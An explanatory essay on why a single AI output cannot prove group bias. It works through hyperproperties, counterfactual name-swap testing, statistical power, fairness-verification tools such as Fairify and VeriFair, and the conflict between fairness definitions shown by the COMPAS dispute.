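# Bias in AI systems as a property of many outputs: why one output cannot prove it, and what can

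## What bias in AI outputs means and what counts as proof of a failure

Bias in an AI system is a "systematic difference in treatment of certain objects, people, or groups in comparison to others", as defined in *Operationalising AI bias standards*, a set of slides on the international standards in this area (Smith, 2023). Bias has long been a concern in hiring, lending and criminal justice, and it remains one where decisions in these fields are automated. Some employers now also use language models, programs that generate text, to read job applications and recommend who should go forward.

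The key word in that definition is "systematic". In *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, published by the US standards institute NIST, Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022) separate bias from random error, which can distort a single result but evens out on average. A screener that rejects good applications at random is unreliable but not biased against anyone. They also point out that engineers and courts use the word differently. To an engineer, a biased system is one that is systematically inaccurate. US courts ask whether a decision treated someone worse than similar people because of a trait such as race or sex (disparate treatment), or whether a neutral-looking policy fell disproportionately on one group (disparate impact). A screener that turns away too many applicants from every group alike is biased in the engineer's sense but probably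 not in either of the courts' senses. The problem of proof arises with the courts' sense, in which groups or individuals fare differently because of a protected attribute, meaning a characteristic such as race, sex or age on which a decision should not depend.

### Witnesses and certificates

Suppose a payroll program crashes when someone enters 29 February as a date of birth. Anyone can enter the date and watch the crash, and this proves the program is faulty because it should accept every valid date. Now suppose an employer's résumé screener rejects a woman with ten years of relevant experience. The rejection may well be unfair, but an even-handed screener would also produce it if it turned down about half of all applicants and would have turned down a man with the same file.

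The date in the payroll example is a failure witness, an object that anyone can check and that proves that a system has violated a stated requirement. A certificate is anything one party gives another to support a claim, and a witness is a certificate that leaves no room for chance. A table of ten thousand screening decisions with a statistical test is also a certificate, but there is some probability, usually small and openly stated, that the conclusion drawn from it is wrong.

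*Characteristics of Harmful Text* (Rauh, Mellor and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes instance harms, which are present in a single output, from distributional harms, which show up only in aggregate. Its example of an instance harm is a slur. The sentence "he was a doctor" harms nobody, but a model that makes doctors male far more often than any other gender, when nothing in the prompt calls for it, may do harm across thousands of such sentences. Only four of the 17 existing tests of harmful text that the paper classifies measured instance harms, so most measured harms that no single output could show.

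A distributional property is a property of the probabilities with which a system gives its outputs, not of any single output. Computer scientists who verify software drew much the same distinction while working on computer security. In *A Temporal Logic of Security* (2013), the simplest requirements can be checked on one run of a program at a time, while others can be checked only by comparing two or more runs. *HyperPCTL* (2018) adds requirements that compare how likely something is across independent runs. One of its examples is about protecting secrets: whatever an outsider can observe must be equally probable whichever secret the program holds. Many people want something similar from a résumé screener, that each result be equally probable whatever the applicant's race.

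Researchers usually check such a requirement with a counterfactual pair, two inputs that are identical except for the signal of a protected attribute, most often a name. *CertiFair* (Khedr and Shoukry, 2022) studies neural networks that sort people into two classes and always return the same answer to the same input. One of the requirements it considers is that two people who differ only in a sensitive attribute must land in the same class. A single pair can prove that a network violates this requirement. The *CertiFair* tool joins two copies of the network side by side, feeds one member of a pair to each, and searches the whole range of permitted inputs for a pair on which the copies disagree. If it can show that no such pair exists, the network meets the requirement. The search is computationally hard in general (NP-hard). The requirement is also strict, since one pair violates it even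 if no real applicant ever resembles that pair, and checking it doesn't show which group fares worse overall.

### A screener with a two-point gap

Language models do not usually fit that pattern. In an invented example, a model screens a very large number of job applications, approving or rejecting each one. It approves 56% when the applications carry names typical of group A and 54% when the same applications carry names typical of group B, a difference of two percentage points.

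Out of every 100 files, the screener rejects 44 when they carry group A names and 46 when they carry group B names, but nothing in a rejected file shows whether it is one of the extra two. An employer who reviewed the rejections one by one could find a defensible reason for each. Yet if 100,000 people from group B apply with files like those in the stock, about 2,000 fewer will be approved than if they had group A names.

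Gaps can be much wider than this. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) examined a standard classifier on Adult, a public dataset used for predicting income. Women received the favourable prediction at 0.078 times the rate of men, and 17 percentage points less often. Those figures imply rates of roughly 18% for men and 1.4% for women, a difference that is obvious without sophisticated statistics. The paper also estimated how far the features that stand in for sex had moved each person's score. The average was a gain of 7.49 points in the favoured group and a loss of 7.95 in the other. One person's shift may help explain one decision, but the averages were needed to connect the shifts with the gap between the groups. Because the study used public data and a classifier built for the purpose, it does not show how large the gaps are in screeners that employers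 use.

The two-point gap is the harder case because chance can easily hide it, or produce something that looks just like it.

### Chance, samples and tests

A language model builds its answer one word or word fragment at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece, and the software running the model usually picks one at random, favoring the likelier ones. A model that screens résumés may therefore approve a résumé the first time and reject the same résumé the second. For any one résumé, the model has some probability of approving it, say 70%, and each answer is a random draw from the distribution of possible answers.

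Operators can turn off the random choice and have the software take the most likely word every time, after which the answers mostly repeat. Some tests also avoid the random choice by working directly with the probabilities that the model assigns, which Rauh and colleagues note as an alternative to scoring the text it produces. Chance still affects the comparison of groups under either method, because the tester has only a sample of résumés, and a different sample would have given somewhat different rates.

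The outputs that a tester collects are a sample. In the invented example, 56% and 54% are the screener's true rates, which no tester observes directly. Suppose a tester submits 1,000 files under group A names and another 1,000 under group B names. The approval counts will be near 560 and 540, but they could easily be 571 and 533, or 548 and 552. In nearly one in five such tests, group B will get more approvals even though the screener disfavours it.

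Statisticians deal with this by working out what chance alone could produce. They start from a null hypothesis, the assumption to be tested, which here is that the screener approves both groups at the same rate. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis were true, of a difference at least as large as the one in the sample. Suppose the tester gets exactly 560 and 540 approvals. A screener with equal rates would produce a gap of 20 or more, in either direction, in about 37% of such tests, so the p-value is 0.37. By a common convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05, and this one is far above that threshold. Schwartz and colleagues describe how US courts have relied on related tests to judge whether a disparity was due to more than chance.

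A p-value of 0.37 means that a fair screener would show a gap at least this large about 37% of the time. People often misread it as the probability that this screener is fair, which depends on other things as well. Another common mistake is to treat a p-value below 0.05 as proof of a gap. About one in twenty tests of screeners with no gap will still give a "significant" result.

A confidence interval gives more information than a yes or no, because it shows a range of values for the true difference that fit the data reasonably well. The usual 95% interval comes from a procedure whose ranges contain the true value in 95% of repetitions. For the tester with 560 and 540 approvals, the interval runs from 2.4 points in favour of group B to 6.4 points in favour of group A. It includes both zero and a gap of six points, three times the real one, so the tester cannot claim to have found a bias and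 the developer cannot claim to have been cleared. With 10,000 files in each batch and the same two percentages, the interval would shrink to between 0.6 and 3.4 points in favour of group A, which excludes zero.

The smaller test lacked power, the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when that difference exists. With 1,000 files in each batch and a significance threshold of 0.05, the power to detect a two-point gap is about 15%. About 85 out of 100 such audits would therefore find no significant difference even though group B loses 2,000 approvals in every 100,000 applications, so that result means little unless the reader also knows the audit's power.

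### Kinds of evidence

Sampling is not the only route to a claim about a distribution. Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness as a Program Property*, treat the matter as a piece of mathematics. They take a small hiring program that looks only at the ranking of an applicant's college and at years of experience, and never at ethnicity. Beside it they set a population model, a description of who applies and how often, in which minority applicants come from colleges that rank five places lower but otherwise have the same spread of experience. The hiring rates follow by calculation. Worked through, their numbers give about 19% for the majority and 9% for the minority. (Swapping the names on these applications would reveal nothing, since the program does not read them.)

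Nobody can do this by hand for more complicated programs. Their tool, FairSquare, treats every possible applicant as a point in space. The applicants whom the program hires fill a region of that space, and the hiring rate is the region's size, weighted by how common each kind of applicant is. FairSquare packs the region with boxes whose weight is easy to compute, and their total weight is a lower bound on the hiring rate. Doing the same for everyone outside the region gives an upper bound. The tool stops once the bounds are tight enough to decide whether the program meets the chosen standard of fairness, and an outside party can then use the boxes to check the sums. This certificate leaves no room for chance, so it counts as a witness, although an unwieldy one. Albarghouthi and colleagues acknowledge that if a program accepts 40% of minority inputs and 70% of majority inputs, the proof may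 involve infinitely many inputs, and it is not obvious how to present that to a human reader.

A mathematical argument of this sort can settle the question, but it requires access to the program's inner workings and holds only for the assumed population. A controlled experiment requires only the ability to submit files and read the answers. Researchers borrowed this method from studies that sent employers matched fictitious applications. It can show that changing the name changed the decisions, but it cannot show by itself which attribute of the name was responsible. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) cautions that names seldom signal one attribute alone. Records of deployed systems show how real applicants fared, but those applicants differ in more than their names, so a gap in the records can have several causes.

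## Why one output, and usually one pair of outputs, cannot prove bias

One crash is enough to prove a fault in the payroll program because the program broke a requirement that each run meets or breaks on its own. Computer scientists call the record of a single run a trace, and this kind of requirement a trace property. A program satisfies a trace property only if all of its traces do. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the example of a rule that a system may not write to the network after reading from a file. One trace in which the system does so proves that it breaks the rule, however it behaves in other runs.

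Clarkson and Schneider also compare two rules about speed. If the average response time within each run must be under one second, one slow run breaks the rule. If the average over all runs must be under one second, a slow run is allowed as long as such runs are rare, which the slow run alone can't show. A requirement on the whole set of a system's runs, like this second rule, is called a hyperproperty. Formally, a trace property is a set of permitted traces, and a hyperproperty is a set of permitted systems. Equal approval rates for two groups are also a requirement on the whole set of runs, so one rejected résumé can't show whether a system meets it.

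Two runs are enough to refute some hyperproperties. The standard example from computer security is noninterference, which requires that secret inputs make no difference to what an outsider can observe. In its simple form, any two runs with the same public inputs must produce the same observable output, so a pair with different outputs violates it. *Software Verification of Hyperproperties Beyond k-Safety* (2022) classes this as a 2-safety property, meaning that two runs together can violate it. *Formalization of security* (2026) gives noninterference as a typical case of hypersafety, the broader class of requirements that nothing go wrong across a set of runs. Replacing the secret with a protected attribute gives a test for bias that needs only two outputs. Whether the test works depends on how the fairness requirement is worded and whether the model always gives the same answer to the same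 input.

### A model that always gives the same answer

Individual fairness requires that similar individuals be treated similarly. Under the strict version described earlier, a classifier must put two people who differ only in a protected attribute in the same class. If the classifier is deterministic, one such pair placed in different classes proves that it violates this requirement.

To find such pairs, Khedr and Shoukry's tool joins two copies of a network and adds a final layer that outputs 0 if the copies agree and 1 if they disagree. This turns a requirement about two runs of the original network into a requirement about one run of the joined network, which must never output 1. Existing software for checking neural networks can then search for an input that breaks this requirement. The search has to cover more than the inputs close to real records. In one test on the Adult income data,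 Khedr and Shoukry found no violating pairs near the training records, but when they divided the full range of inputs into regions, only 57% of the regions were free of such pairs.

Biswas and Rajan (2022), in *Fairify*, ran a similar search on 25 networks that predict income, credit risk or whether a bank's client will take up a deposit. Many came from Kaggle, a site where programmers share models. Their method gives two copies of the network to a solver, a program that looks for values that satisfy a list of constraints. Here, the two inputs must differ only in the protected attribute, and the copies must put them in opposite classes. When Biswas and Rajan tried this directly, the solver reached an answer for only one of the networks within a 30-hour limit.

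Their tool, Fairify, makes the problem smaller by dividing the range of inputs into regions and, for each region, removing neurons (the network's small computing units) that always output zero there. This doesn't change any of the network's answers in that region. If the solver still runs out of time, Fairify also removes neurons that seem to be almost always inactive. That could change an answer, so a pair found this way should be checked on the original network before anyone relies on it. Fairify found violating pairs for 19 of the 25 networks when given half an hour for each, and for three more when given an hour and smaller regions. It did not certify any of the 25 as fair over the whole range of inputs.

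In one of these pairs, both people are 89 years old and work 59 hours a week. They match on every recorded attribute except race, but the network puts them in different classes. Under the strict requirement, this pair is enough to prove bias.

One pair of outputs no longer proves a violation if individual fairness is defined as a limit on a probability. Albarghouthi and colleagues define it this way: if someone draws two similar people at random, the chance that the program treats them differently must be below some small number. Finding one such pair shows that the chance isn't zero, but it may still be well below the limit.

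### Claims about rates

Group fairness is defined in terms of probabilities. One common version requires that the rate at which a program hires minority applicants, divided by the rate for everyone else, be above a chosen threshold. These rates depend on who applies, so the same program can be fair for one pool of applicants and unfair for another. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, notes that such criteria usually refer to a distribution of inputs that describes the population, rather than to a fixed set of test cases.

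A single rejection is compatible with any hiring rate below 100%. Even a large sample leaves some probability of error. The exceptions are cases where the tester doesn't need a sample.

One exception is a complete record. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, model a series of decisions as tosses of coins whose bias may change over time. A program can track the share of heads so far exactly by storing and updating one number. The bias of the coins is hidden, so an observer can only estimate it within an interval that has some chance of being wrong. Similarly, an employer that has logged every decision in a hiring round can calculate the two groups' approval rates for that round exactly, but can only estimate the probabilities behind those decisions and the rates in the next round. Cano and colleagues show that without any assumption about how the coins change, no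 observer can put reliable bounds on the long-run share of heads, because even if every toss so far has been tails, every toss after some later point could be heads. A practical version of this problem occurs when a vendor replaces its model.

The other exception requires the program's code and a population model. FairSquare, the tool by Albarghouthi and colleagues, uses both to calculate guaranteed bounds on the hiring rates. It works only for very small programs. *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama, 2019) reports that the largest neural network in FairSquare's own test set had 37 parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine a network's behaviour. More recent methods are designed specifically for neural networks. One by Boetius and colleagues (2025), described in the 2026 survey, repeatedly splits the range of inputs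 and calculates upper and lower bounds on the probabilities.

Bastani and colleagues give up certainty for speed. Their tool, VeriFair, needs a population model and the ability to run the program, but not the program's code. One of their examples is a program that offers a job to anyone who went to a top-five college or has more than five years of experience. In the population model, men and women come from equally ranked colleges, but men have 15 years of experience on average and women have ten. The requirement is the "80% rule", a guideline under which women must receive offers at no less than 80% of the men's rate. VeriFair draws random men and women from the model, runs the program on each and counts the offers. After each round it calculates how far the observed rates could plausibly be from the true rates, and it stops once the ratio is clearly on one side of 80%. The usual formulas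 for this margin assume a number of draws fixed in advance, so VeriFair uses one that stays valid however many draws it makes.

Worked out by hand, the true rates are about 98% for men and 84% for women, a ratio of 0.86, so the program passes. If the ratio had been exactly 0.8, VeriFair might never have stopped, because no finite number of draws would have put it clearly above or below that cutoff.

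VeriFair's user chooses the acceptable probability of error. Bastani and colleagues set it at one in ten billion for a network with about 16 million parameters, and the tool finished in under 12 minutes. Strictly speaking, the result is still not a witness, because it could be wrong by chance. At that error rate, though, the population model is a much bigger source of doubt than the sampling.

Group rates can be estimated from a single run of a system, but that run is a long series of decisions. *Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness under Partial Observations* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Mallik, 2023) describes software that monitors a bank's lending decisions, with access to each applicant's group but not their credit score, and updates its estimate of the gap between groups after each decision. The estimate comes with a probability of error and depends on assumptions about the bank's process, including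 that the process has settled into a stable pattern.

Even an exactly calculated gap is hard to show to anyone. A pair of 89-year-olds can be described in two lines, and a reader can see what is wrong. Albarghouthi and colleagues found it hard to present a gap between 40% and 70%, which has no particular input to point to.

### A model that samples its answers

The simple two-run test no longer works when a language model picks its words partly at random, because two runs can produce different outputs even when the name stays the same. *Software Verification of Hyperproperties Beyond k-Safety* describes the equivalent problem in security, where a program's random choices make it violate simple noninterference even if it leaks nothing.

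Security researchers usually fix this with a weaker requirement called generalized noninterference. Roughly, anything an outsider might observe when the program holds one secret must also be possible when it holds another. No fixed number of runs can show that a program violates this requirement, because the matching run may not have happened yet. The requirement is also far too weak for hiring. A screener that approved group A 99% of the time and group B 1% of the time would pass, because both groups can get either result. A useful requirement has to compare probabilities, and a pair of outputs, one for each group, provides only one draw from each of the two distributions being compared.

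The invented screener from the previous section shows how little one decision from each group can reveal. It approves 56% of applications under group A names and 54% under group B names. Suppose a fair screener approves 55% of both and, for simplicity, that each screener gives all applications within a group the same chance of approval. A tester who has no idea which screener is in use starts with one-to-one odds of bias. Each piece of evidence multiplies those odds by its probability under the biased screener divided by its probability under the fair one.

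| What the tester sees | Probability if biased | Probability if fair | Odds of bias multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group B rejection | 46% | 45% | 1.02 |
| A pair: A approved, B rejected | 25.8% | 24.8% | 1.04 |
| A pair: A rejected, B approved | 23.8% | 24.8% | 0.96 |
| A pair: both approved or both rejected | 50.5% | 50.5% | 1.00 |

A single rejection barely changes the odds (the likelihood ratio is 0.46/0.45). A discordant pair, in which the two files receive different decisions, is slightly stronger evidence. If the screener approves the file under the group A name and rejects it under the group B name, the tester's belief that the screener is biased should rise from 50% to 51%. The fair screener produces this pattern in about a quarter of all pairs, and the next pair may well favor group B instead.

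The evidence is weaker still if someone selected the pair. Suppose a critic tries ten files and publishes one that the screener approved for group A and rejected for group B. The biased screener would produce at least one such pair 94.9% of the time, and the fair one 94.2% of the time. Unless the critic also reports the other nine files, the published pair raises the odds that the screener is biased by less than 1%.

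These figures depend on the small gap and on how erratic both screeners are. If a model approved a particular file 99% of the time under one name and 1% of the time under the other, a single discordant pair would be much stronger evidence. A tester could get even stronger evidence by submitting each version of the file a hundred times. If the model approved it 98 times under one name and three times under the other, that would prove beyond reasonable doubt that the name matters for this file. The proof would still be statistical, because it would rest on 200 outputs from one pair of inputs.

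Another option is to turn off the random choice of words by setting the model's temperature, which controls that randomness, to 0, but this doesn't guarantee identical answers. Computers round the results of arithmetic, and the rounding can depend on the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which may change with the number of other requests the server is handling. If two words are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the words after it can then change too.

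A model at temperature 0 would be a different system from the one that samples, even if it were perfectly repeatable. Clarkson and Schneider give an example of why this matters. A program randomly chooses whether to output 0, 1 or a secret bit, so its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is. If the program is changed to always output the secret, it produces only outputs that the original could have produced, but it now reveals the secret every time.

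A pair of outputs from a screener that answers in one word can also mislead. If the screener has a 51% chance of approving a file under one name and a 49% chance under the other, then at temperature 0 it will always approve the first version and always reject the second, which makes a two-point difference look absolute. If the chances are 90% and 60%, it will approve both versions every time, and the pair won't show the 30-point gap. A pair collected at temperature 0 is good evidence about a screener that runs at temperature 0, but an employer may be using a different setting.

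### When the output gives the reason

Some single outputs seem to prove bias. If an AI screener rejects an application and the reason given in its output is that the applicant is a woman, a dataset seems unnecessary.

One output can prove that a screener has broken a rule against ever giving a person's sex as a ground for a decision. That rule is a trace property, meaning that a single output can violate it. If the screener gives a woman's sex as a ground for rejecting her, it has broken the rule, and an employer would have good reason to stop using it that day. But explicit use of the attribute is different from a gap in approval rates. A screener might produce such a sentence once in 100,000 applications and still approve men and women at the same rate. It might also have rejected a man with the same file and given some other reason, since the explanation is itself generated text and need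 not describe what produced the decision.

The sentence is still evidence about the rates. If even-handed screeners almost never write such things and biased ones sometimes do, it could raise the odds of bias far more than an ordinary rejection does. How much more depends on how often each kind of screener would write it, which one output doesn't show.

The reverse inference is much weaker. A rejection that cites "limited experience" doesn't show that sex played no part. Bastani and colleagues point out that models often reconstruct attributes such as race and gender from other information, even when developers withhold them. The hiring program that Albarghouthi and colleagues analysed never looked at ethnicity, yet it hired the majority at about twice the minority's rate. It could still have given a true and neutral reason for every rejection, based on college ranking and experience. Reading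 the explanations checks only for explicit use of a protected attribute.

### Sensitivity and disadvantage

A model is sensitive to a name if changing the name can change its decision. This is easy to confuse with systematically disadvantaging a group. A single pair of outputs can prove sensitivity if the model is deterministic, but it can't prove systematic disadvantage for any kind of model.

A deterministic screener might review 1,000 files twice, once under a group A name and once under a group B name, and change its decision on 100 of them. If it approves only the group A version in 60 of those cases and only the group B version in 40, group B's approval rate is two percentage points lower. If the split is 50 and 50, the approval rates are equal. Someone who sees only one pair in which only the group A version was approved can't tell which split it came from. Real audits of language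 models also find some pairs that favor one group and some that favor the other.

Biswas and Rajan note that a test of group rates can miss discrimination when both groups suffer equal amounts of it. A screener with a 50–50 split would pass such a test even though it decided 100 applications based on a name.

A single pair of outputs also can't show how widely a network violates individual fairness. Fairify found that two networks trained on the same German credit data both violate it with respect to sex. For one network, it found violating pairs in 195 of the 201 regions of possible inputs. For the other, it found them in two regions and proved that the remaining 199 contained none.

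*Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (Zhao, Toda and Kitamura, 2025) presents a tool for estimating the missing number, the share of inputs for which a change in the protected attribute, sometimes together with small changes in other attributes, would change the result. The tool works on models that combine many decision trees, which practitioners often prefer for data in tables. Such a model divides the possible inputs into a finite number of boxes and gives the same answer everywhere inside a box, so the tool can calculate upper and lower bounds on the share by comparing boxes. This measures sensitivity much better than one pair does. It still doesn't measure disadvantage, because it gives every possible input the same weight, however unlikely such an applicant may be, and because it counts changes in either direction.

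Proof of bias against a group also doesn't show which of its members were harmed. Suppose someone has proved that the deterministic screener approves 560 of the 1,000 files under group A names and 540 under group B names. We can infer only that, of the 460 files it rejects under group B names, it would have approved at least 20 under group A names. The number was 60 in the example, but it could be as high as 460 if the screener also favoured group B on 440 other files. A tester who has run every file under both names can list the files rejected only under group B names, but a rejected applicant who knows only the rates can't tell whether hers is one of them. This is a serious difficulty in a legal claim about one person.

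If the screener samples its answers, no such list exists. Under a group A name, the same woman would have received another random draw, and nobody can know what the result would have been. The screener lowered her chance of approval. If the gap is the same for every file, it lowered the chance of every group B applicant by two percentage points, including those it approved.

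## Which definition of fairness the evidence is tested against

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely criminal defendants are to reoffend, was biased against black defendants. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating meant the same thing whatever the defendant's race, because about equal shares of the black and white defendants who received one did reoffend. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, confirmed both claims using ProPublica's records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida.

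The two sides disagreed about what makes such a tool fair, so more data would not have settled the argument. Anyone who claims to have proved a résumé screener biased or unbiased faces the same problem.

### Definitions that compare groups

Let D be the screener's decision, with D = 1 for approval, and let G be the applicant's group, A or B. The employer wants to know Y, which is 1 if the applicant is qualified. P(D = 1 | G = A) is the probability that an applicant from group A is approved.

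Demographic parity requires equal approval rates:

P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B)

To check demographic parity, a tester needs to know only each applicant's group and whether they were accepted. Hardt, Price and Srebro object in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) that an employer could meet this requirement by accepting qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, as long as the percentages matched. They note that this can happen without ill will when developers have little data on one group. Demographic parity also rules out a perfectly accurate screener whenever the groups differ in their share of qualified applicants.

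Their alternative, equalized odds, compares people who have the same true outcome:

P(D = 1 | G = A, Y = y) = P(D = 1 | G = B, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

Equalized odds requires that qualified applicants have the same chance of approval in both groups, and that unqualified applicants in one group have the same chance as unqualified applicants in the other. A weaker version, called equal opportunity, requires this only for the qualified. The tester needs to know every applicant's group, decision and true outcome. In hiring, the outcomes are hard to get because an employer rarely learns how a rejected applicant would have done.

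Northpointe relied on equal predictive value, also called predictive parity:

P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = B)

Among approved applicants, the same share must be qualified in each group. This needs outcomes only for the people whom the screener approved, which makes it easier to check. (For COMPAS, D = 1 stands for a high-risk rating and Y = 1 for reoffending, so there D = 1 is the decision nobody wants.)

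### Why the definitions conflict

Suppose 1,000 people apply from each group, and 50% of group A and 30% of group B are qualified. The screener approves 80% of the qualified applicants in each group, and 80% of the people it approves in each group are qualified.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 500 | 300 |
| Qualified and approved | 400 | 240 |
| Unqualified and approved | 100 | 60 |
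| Approval rate | 50% | 30% |
| Share of approved applicants who are qualified | 80% | 80% |
| Share of qualified applicants who get approval | 80% | 80% |
| Share of unqualified applicants who get approval | 20% | 8.6% |

These decisions satisfy equal predictive value and equal opportunity but violate demographic parity. They also violate equalized odds, because an unqualified applicant from group A is more than twice as likely to be accepted as one from group B.

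The other numbers in the table force this last difference. Let p be a group's base rate, the share of its members who are qualified. Let FNR be the false negative rate, the share of qualified applicants whom the screener rejects, and let PPV (positive predictive value) be the share of approved applicants who are qualified. Out of N applicants, the screener approves p × (1 − FNR) × N qualified ones. For each of them it also approves (1 − PPV)/PPV unqualified ones. Dividing the number of unqualified approvals by the number of unqualified applicants, (1 − p) × N, gives the false positive rate:

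FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%, for group A and 0.43 × 0.25 × 0.8, or about 8.6%, for group B. If PPV and FNR are the same for both groups, only p/(1 − p) differs, so the false positive rates must differ too. The practical exception is a screener that never approves an unqualified applicant, because its false positive rate is zero for both groups.

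The employer could remove the difference by approving 140 unqualified applicants from group B instead of 60. But then only 63% of group B's approved applicants would be qualified, compared with 80% of group A's, and a manager who knew this would have a reason to distrust group B's approvals. Demographic parity would require 500 approvals from group B. At least 200 of them would go to unqualified people, because the group has only 300 qualified applicants.

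In the Broward County data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With those base rates, even if positive predictive value and false negative rate had been equal across races, black defendants who did not reoffend would still have received high-risk ratings about 1.6 times as often as white defendants who did not reoffend. ProPublica's figure was higher partly because the false negative rates also differed. Chouldechova found that the imbalance in error rates persisted at the stricter cutoff that some of ProPublica's critics preferred.

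The same conflict arises when a system gives scores instead of yes-or-no decisions. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) prove that scores between 0 and 1 can meet three conditions together only if the two groups have equal base rates or the scores predict perfectly. The first condition is that the scores are calibrated within each group, so that 70% of the people in each group with a score of 0.7 are qualified. The second is that qualified people have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that unqualified people do too.

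This is because calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, p. If qualified members average s and unqualified members average t, then p × s + (1 − p) × t = p, which rearranges to t = p/(1 − p) × (1 − s). Two groups with different base rates can share the same s and t only if s = 1 and t = 0, which is perfect prediction. With base rates of 50% and 30% and s = 0.8 in both groups, unqualified members would average 0.2 in group A and 0.086 in group B. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that meeting the conditions even approximately requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction.

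They conclude that outside these special cases, people can always find natural grounds to criticise a set of risk scores as biased. I would add that people can usually find grounds to defend the scores too. Critics and vendors who pick the definition after seeing the data both have a good chance of finding one that supports their side.

The base rates can be unreliable. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) describes a city that predicts crime from arrest records. Arrests are more common where there are more police, so a person with no record may have committed a crime without being caught. Equalized odds and equal predictive value both treat the recorded outcome as the truth, so a system can satisfy either one while reproducing the bias in the records.

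### Definitions about individuals

The group definitions use only decisions, groups and outcomes. Hardt and colleagues prove that such tests cannot distinguish between certain situations where the statistics are identical but the decisions were made in ways people might judge differently. Other definitions use more information about each person.

The strict version of individual fairness in the previous section covered only people who differ in nothing but a protected attribute. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, give a general version that also applies to systems that decide partly at random. For any two people i and j:

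TV(M(i), M(j)) ≤ d(i, j)

Here M(i) is the distribution of decisions that person i faces, and d(i, j) measures, from 0 to 1, how much persons i and j differ in ways that matter for the task. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of outcomes. For a yes-or-no decision, it is the difference between the two approval probabilities. If one applicant has a 70% chance of approval and another has 60%, the screener treats them fairly only if d between them is at least 0.1.

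A tester needs the measure d and each person's approval probability, which for a language model usually has to be estimated from many runs on the same file. Dwork and colleagues call the measure one of the most challenging parts of their proposal. They want it to be public and open to revision, and suggest that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation propose it. Until someone does, two testers with the same approval probabilities can use different measures and reach opposite verdicts.

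Counterfactual fairness, the definition that Kusner and colleagues propose, concerns one person in two possible worlds:

P(D(A) = 1 | X = x, G = A) = P(D(B) = 1 | X = x, G = A)

X is the rest of the person's file. D(A) is the decision this person would receive as a member of group A, and D(B) is the decision they would receive if their group, and everything group membership influences, changed to match group B. The same equation must hold for people who start in group B. A tester needs the person's file, access to the system and a causal model, which is a set of assumed equations for how group membership affects the other attributes. The tester uses the file to infer the background factors that group membership doesn't affect, switches the group in the equations, and recalculates the file and then the decision.

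"Counterfactual Fairness" gives an example in which aggressive drivers prefer red cars, and so do members of one racial group, who are no more aggressive than anyone else. An insurer that sets premiums by car colour will overcharge that group, even if it never looks at race. Changing only the race on the form would leave the premium the same, but changing race in the causal model also changes the probable colour of the car, and therefore the premium.

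Kusner and colleagues use this definition to avoid the conflict over base rates. If the rates differ because group membership itself affects people's outcomes, they would predict from factors that group membership doesn't influence, instead of trying to match those outcomes. This works only if the causal model is right, and they acknowledge that specifying one requires strong assumptions.

### What randomising names changes

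A name-swap experiment removes the base-rate conflict. The tester submits every file under both kinds of name, so the two groups contain the same files and the same share p of qualified applicants. A screener can then satisfy demographic parity, equalized odds and equal predictive value at once, and any screener that ignores names will.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tests demographic parity, as such experiments usually do, on a population that the researchers constructed. Its main measure is the approval rate for a set of profiles under White names minus the rate for the same profiles under Black names.

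Dwork and colleagues show that individual fairness guarantees equal group rates only if the groups consist of similar people. Here the groups consist of files that are identical except for the name, so if their true approval rates differ, the name changed the chance of approval for at least some files. Equal rates don't prove that the name had no effect, since differences in opposite directions can cancel out.

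Two groups can also have equal approval rates but unequal error rates. Suppose 500 of 1,000 files are from qualified applicants. Under group A names, the screener approves 450 of the qualified files and 100 of the unqualified ones. Under group B names, it approves 400 and 150. Both approval rates are 55%, but the false negative rate, the share of qualified applicants rejected, is 10% for group A and 20% for group B.

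To find this, the tester must know which files deserved approval. Synthetic files make that easier. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* tested how eight language models respond to Chilean surnames, using 192 invented profiles. A fixed rule set each profile's merit score from four kinds of evidence. Real résumés have no such score unless someone rates them, and the raters may be biased too.

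### Direction, spread and free text

Testers who agree to compare approval rates still have to decide whether a gap in favour of a minority counts as bias. Bastani and colleagues check only that the ratio of the minority's approval rate to the majority's meets a minimum, so a screener that strongly favours the minority passes. The same screener would fail a test that requires equal rates.

The choice of definition matters for language models because many of the reported gender gaps favour women. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes an evaluation by Rozado of 22 models across 70 professions, in which nearly all the models favoured female candidates, though results from other studies differ in direction. A gap that favours women violates a definition of fairness that forbids a screener from treating anyone worse because of sex, but not one that forbids it only from adding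 to women's disadvantage at work.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) take the second view in *JobFair*. They removed names and signs of gender from 300 real résumés in healthcare, finance and construction, then made three versions of each, one labelled male, one labelled female and one with no gender given. Ten language models scored every version from 0 to 10. Seven favoured women over men by a statistically significant amount in at least one industry.

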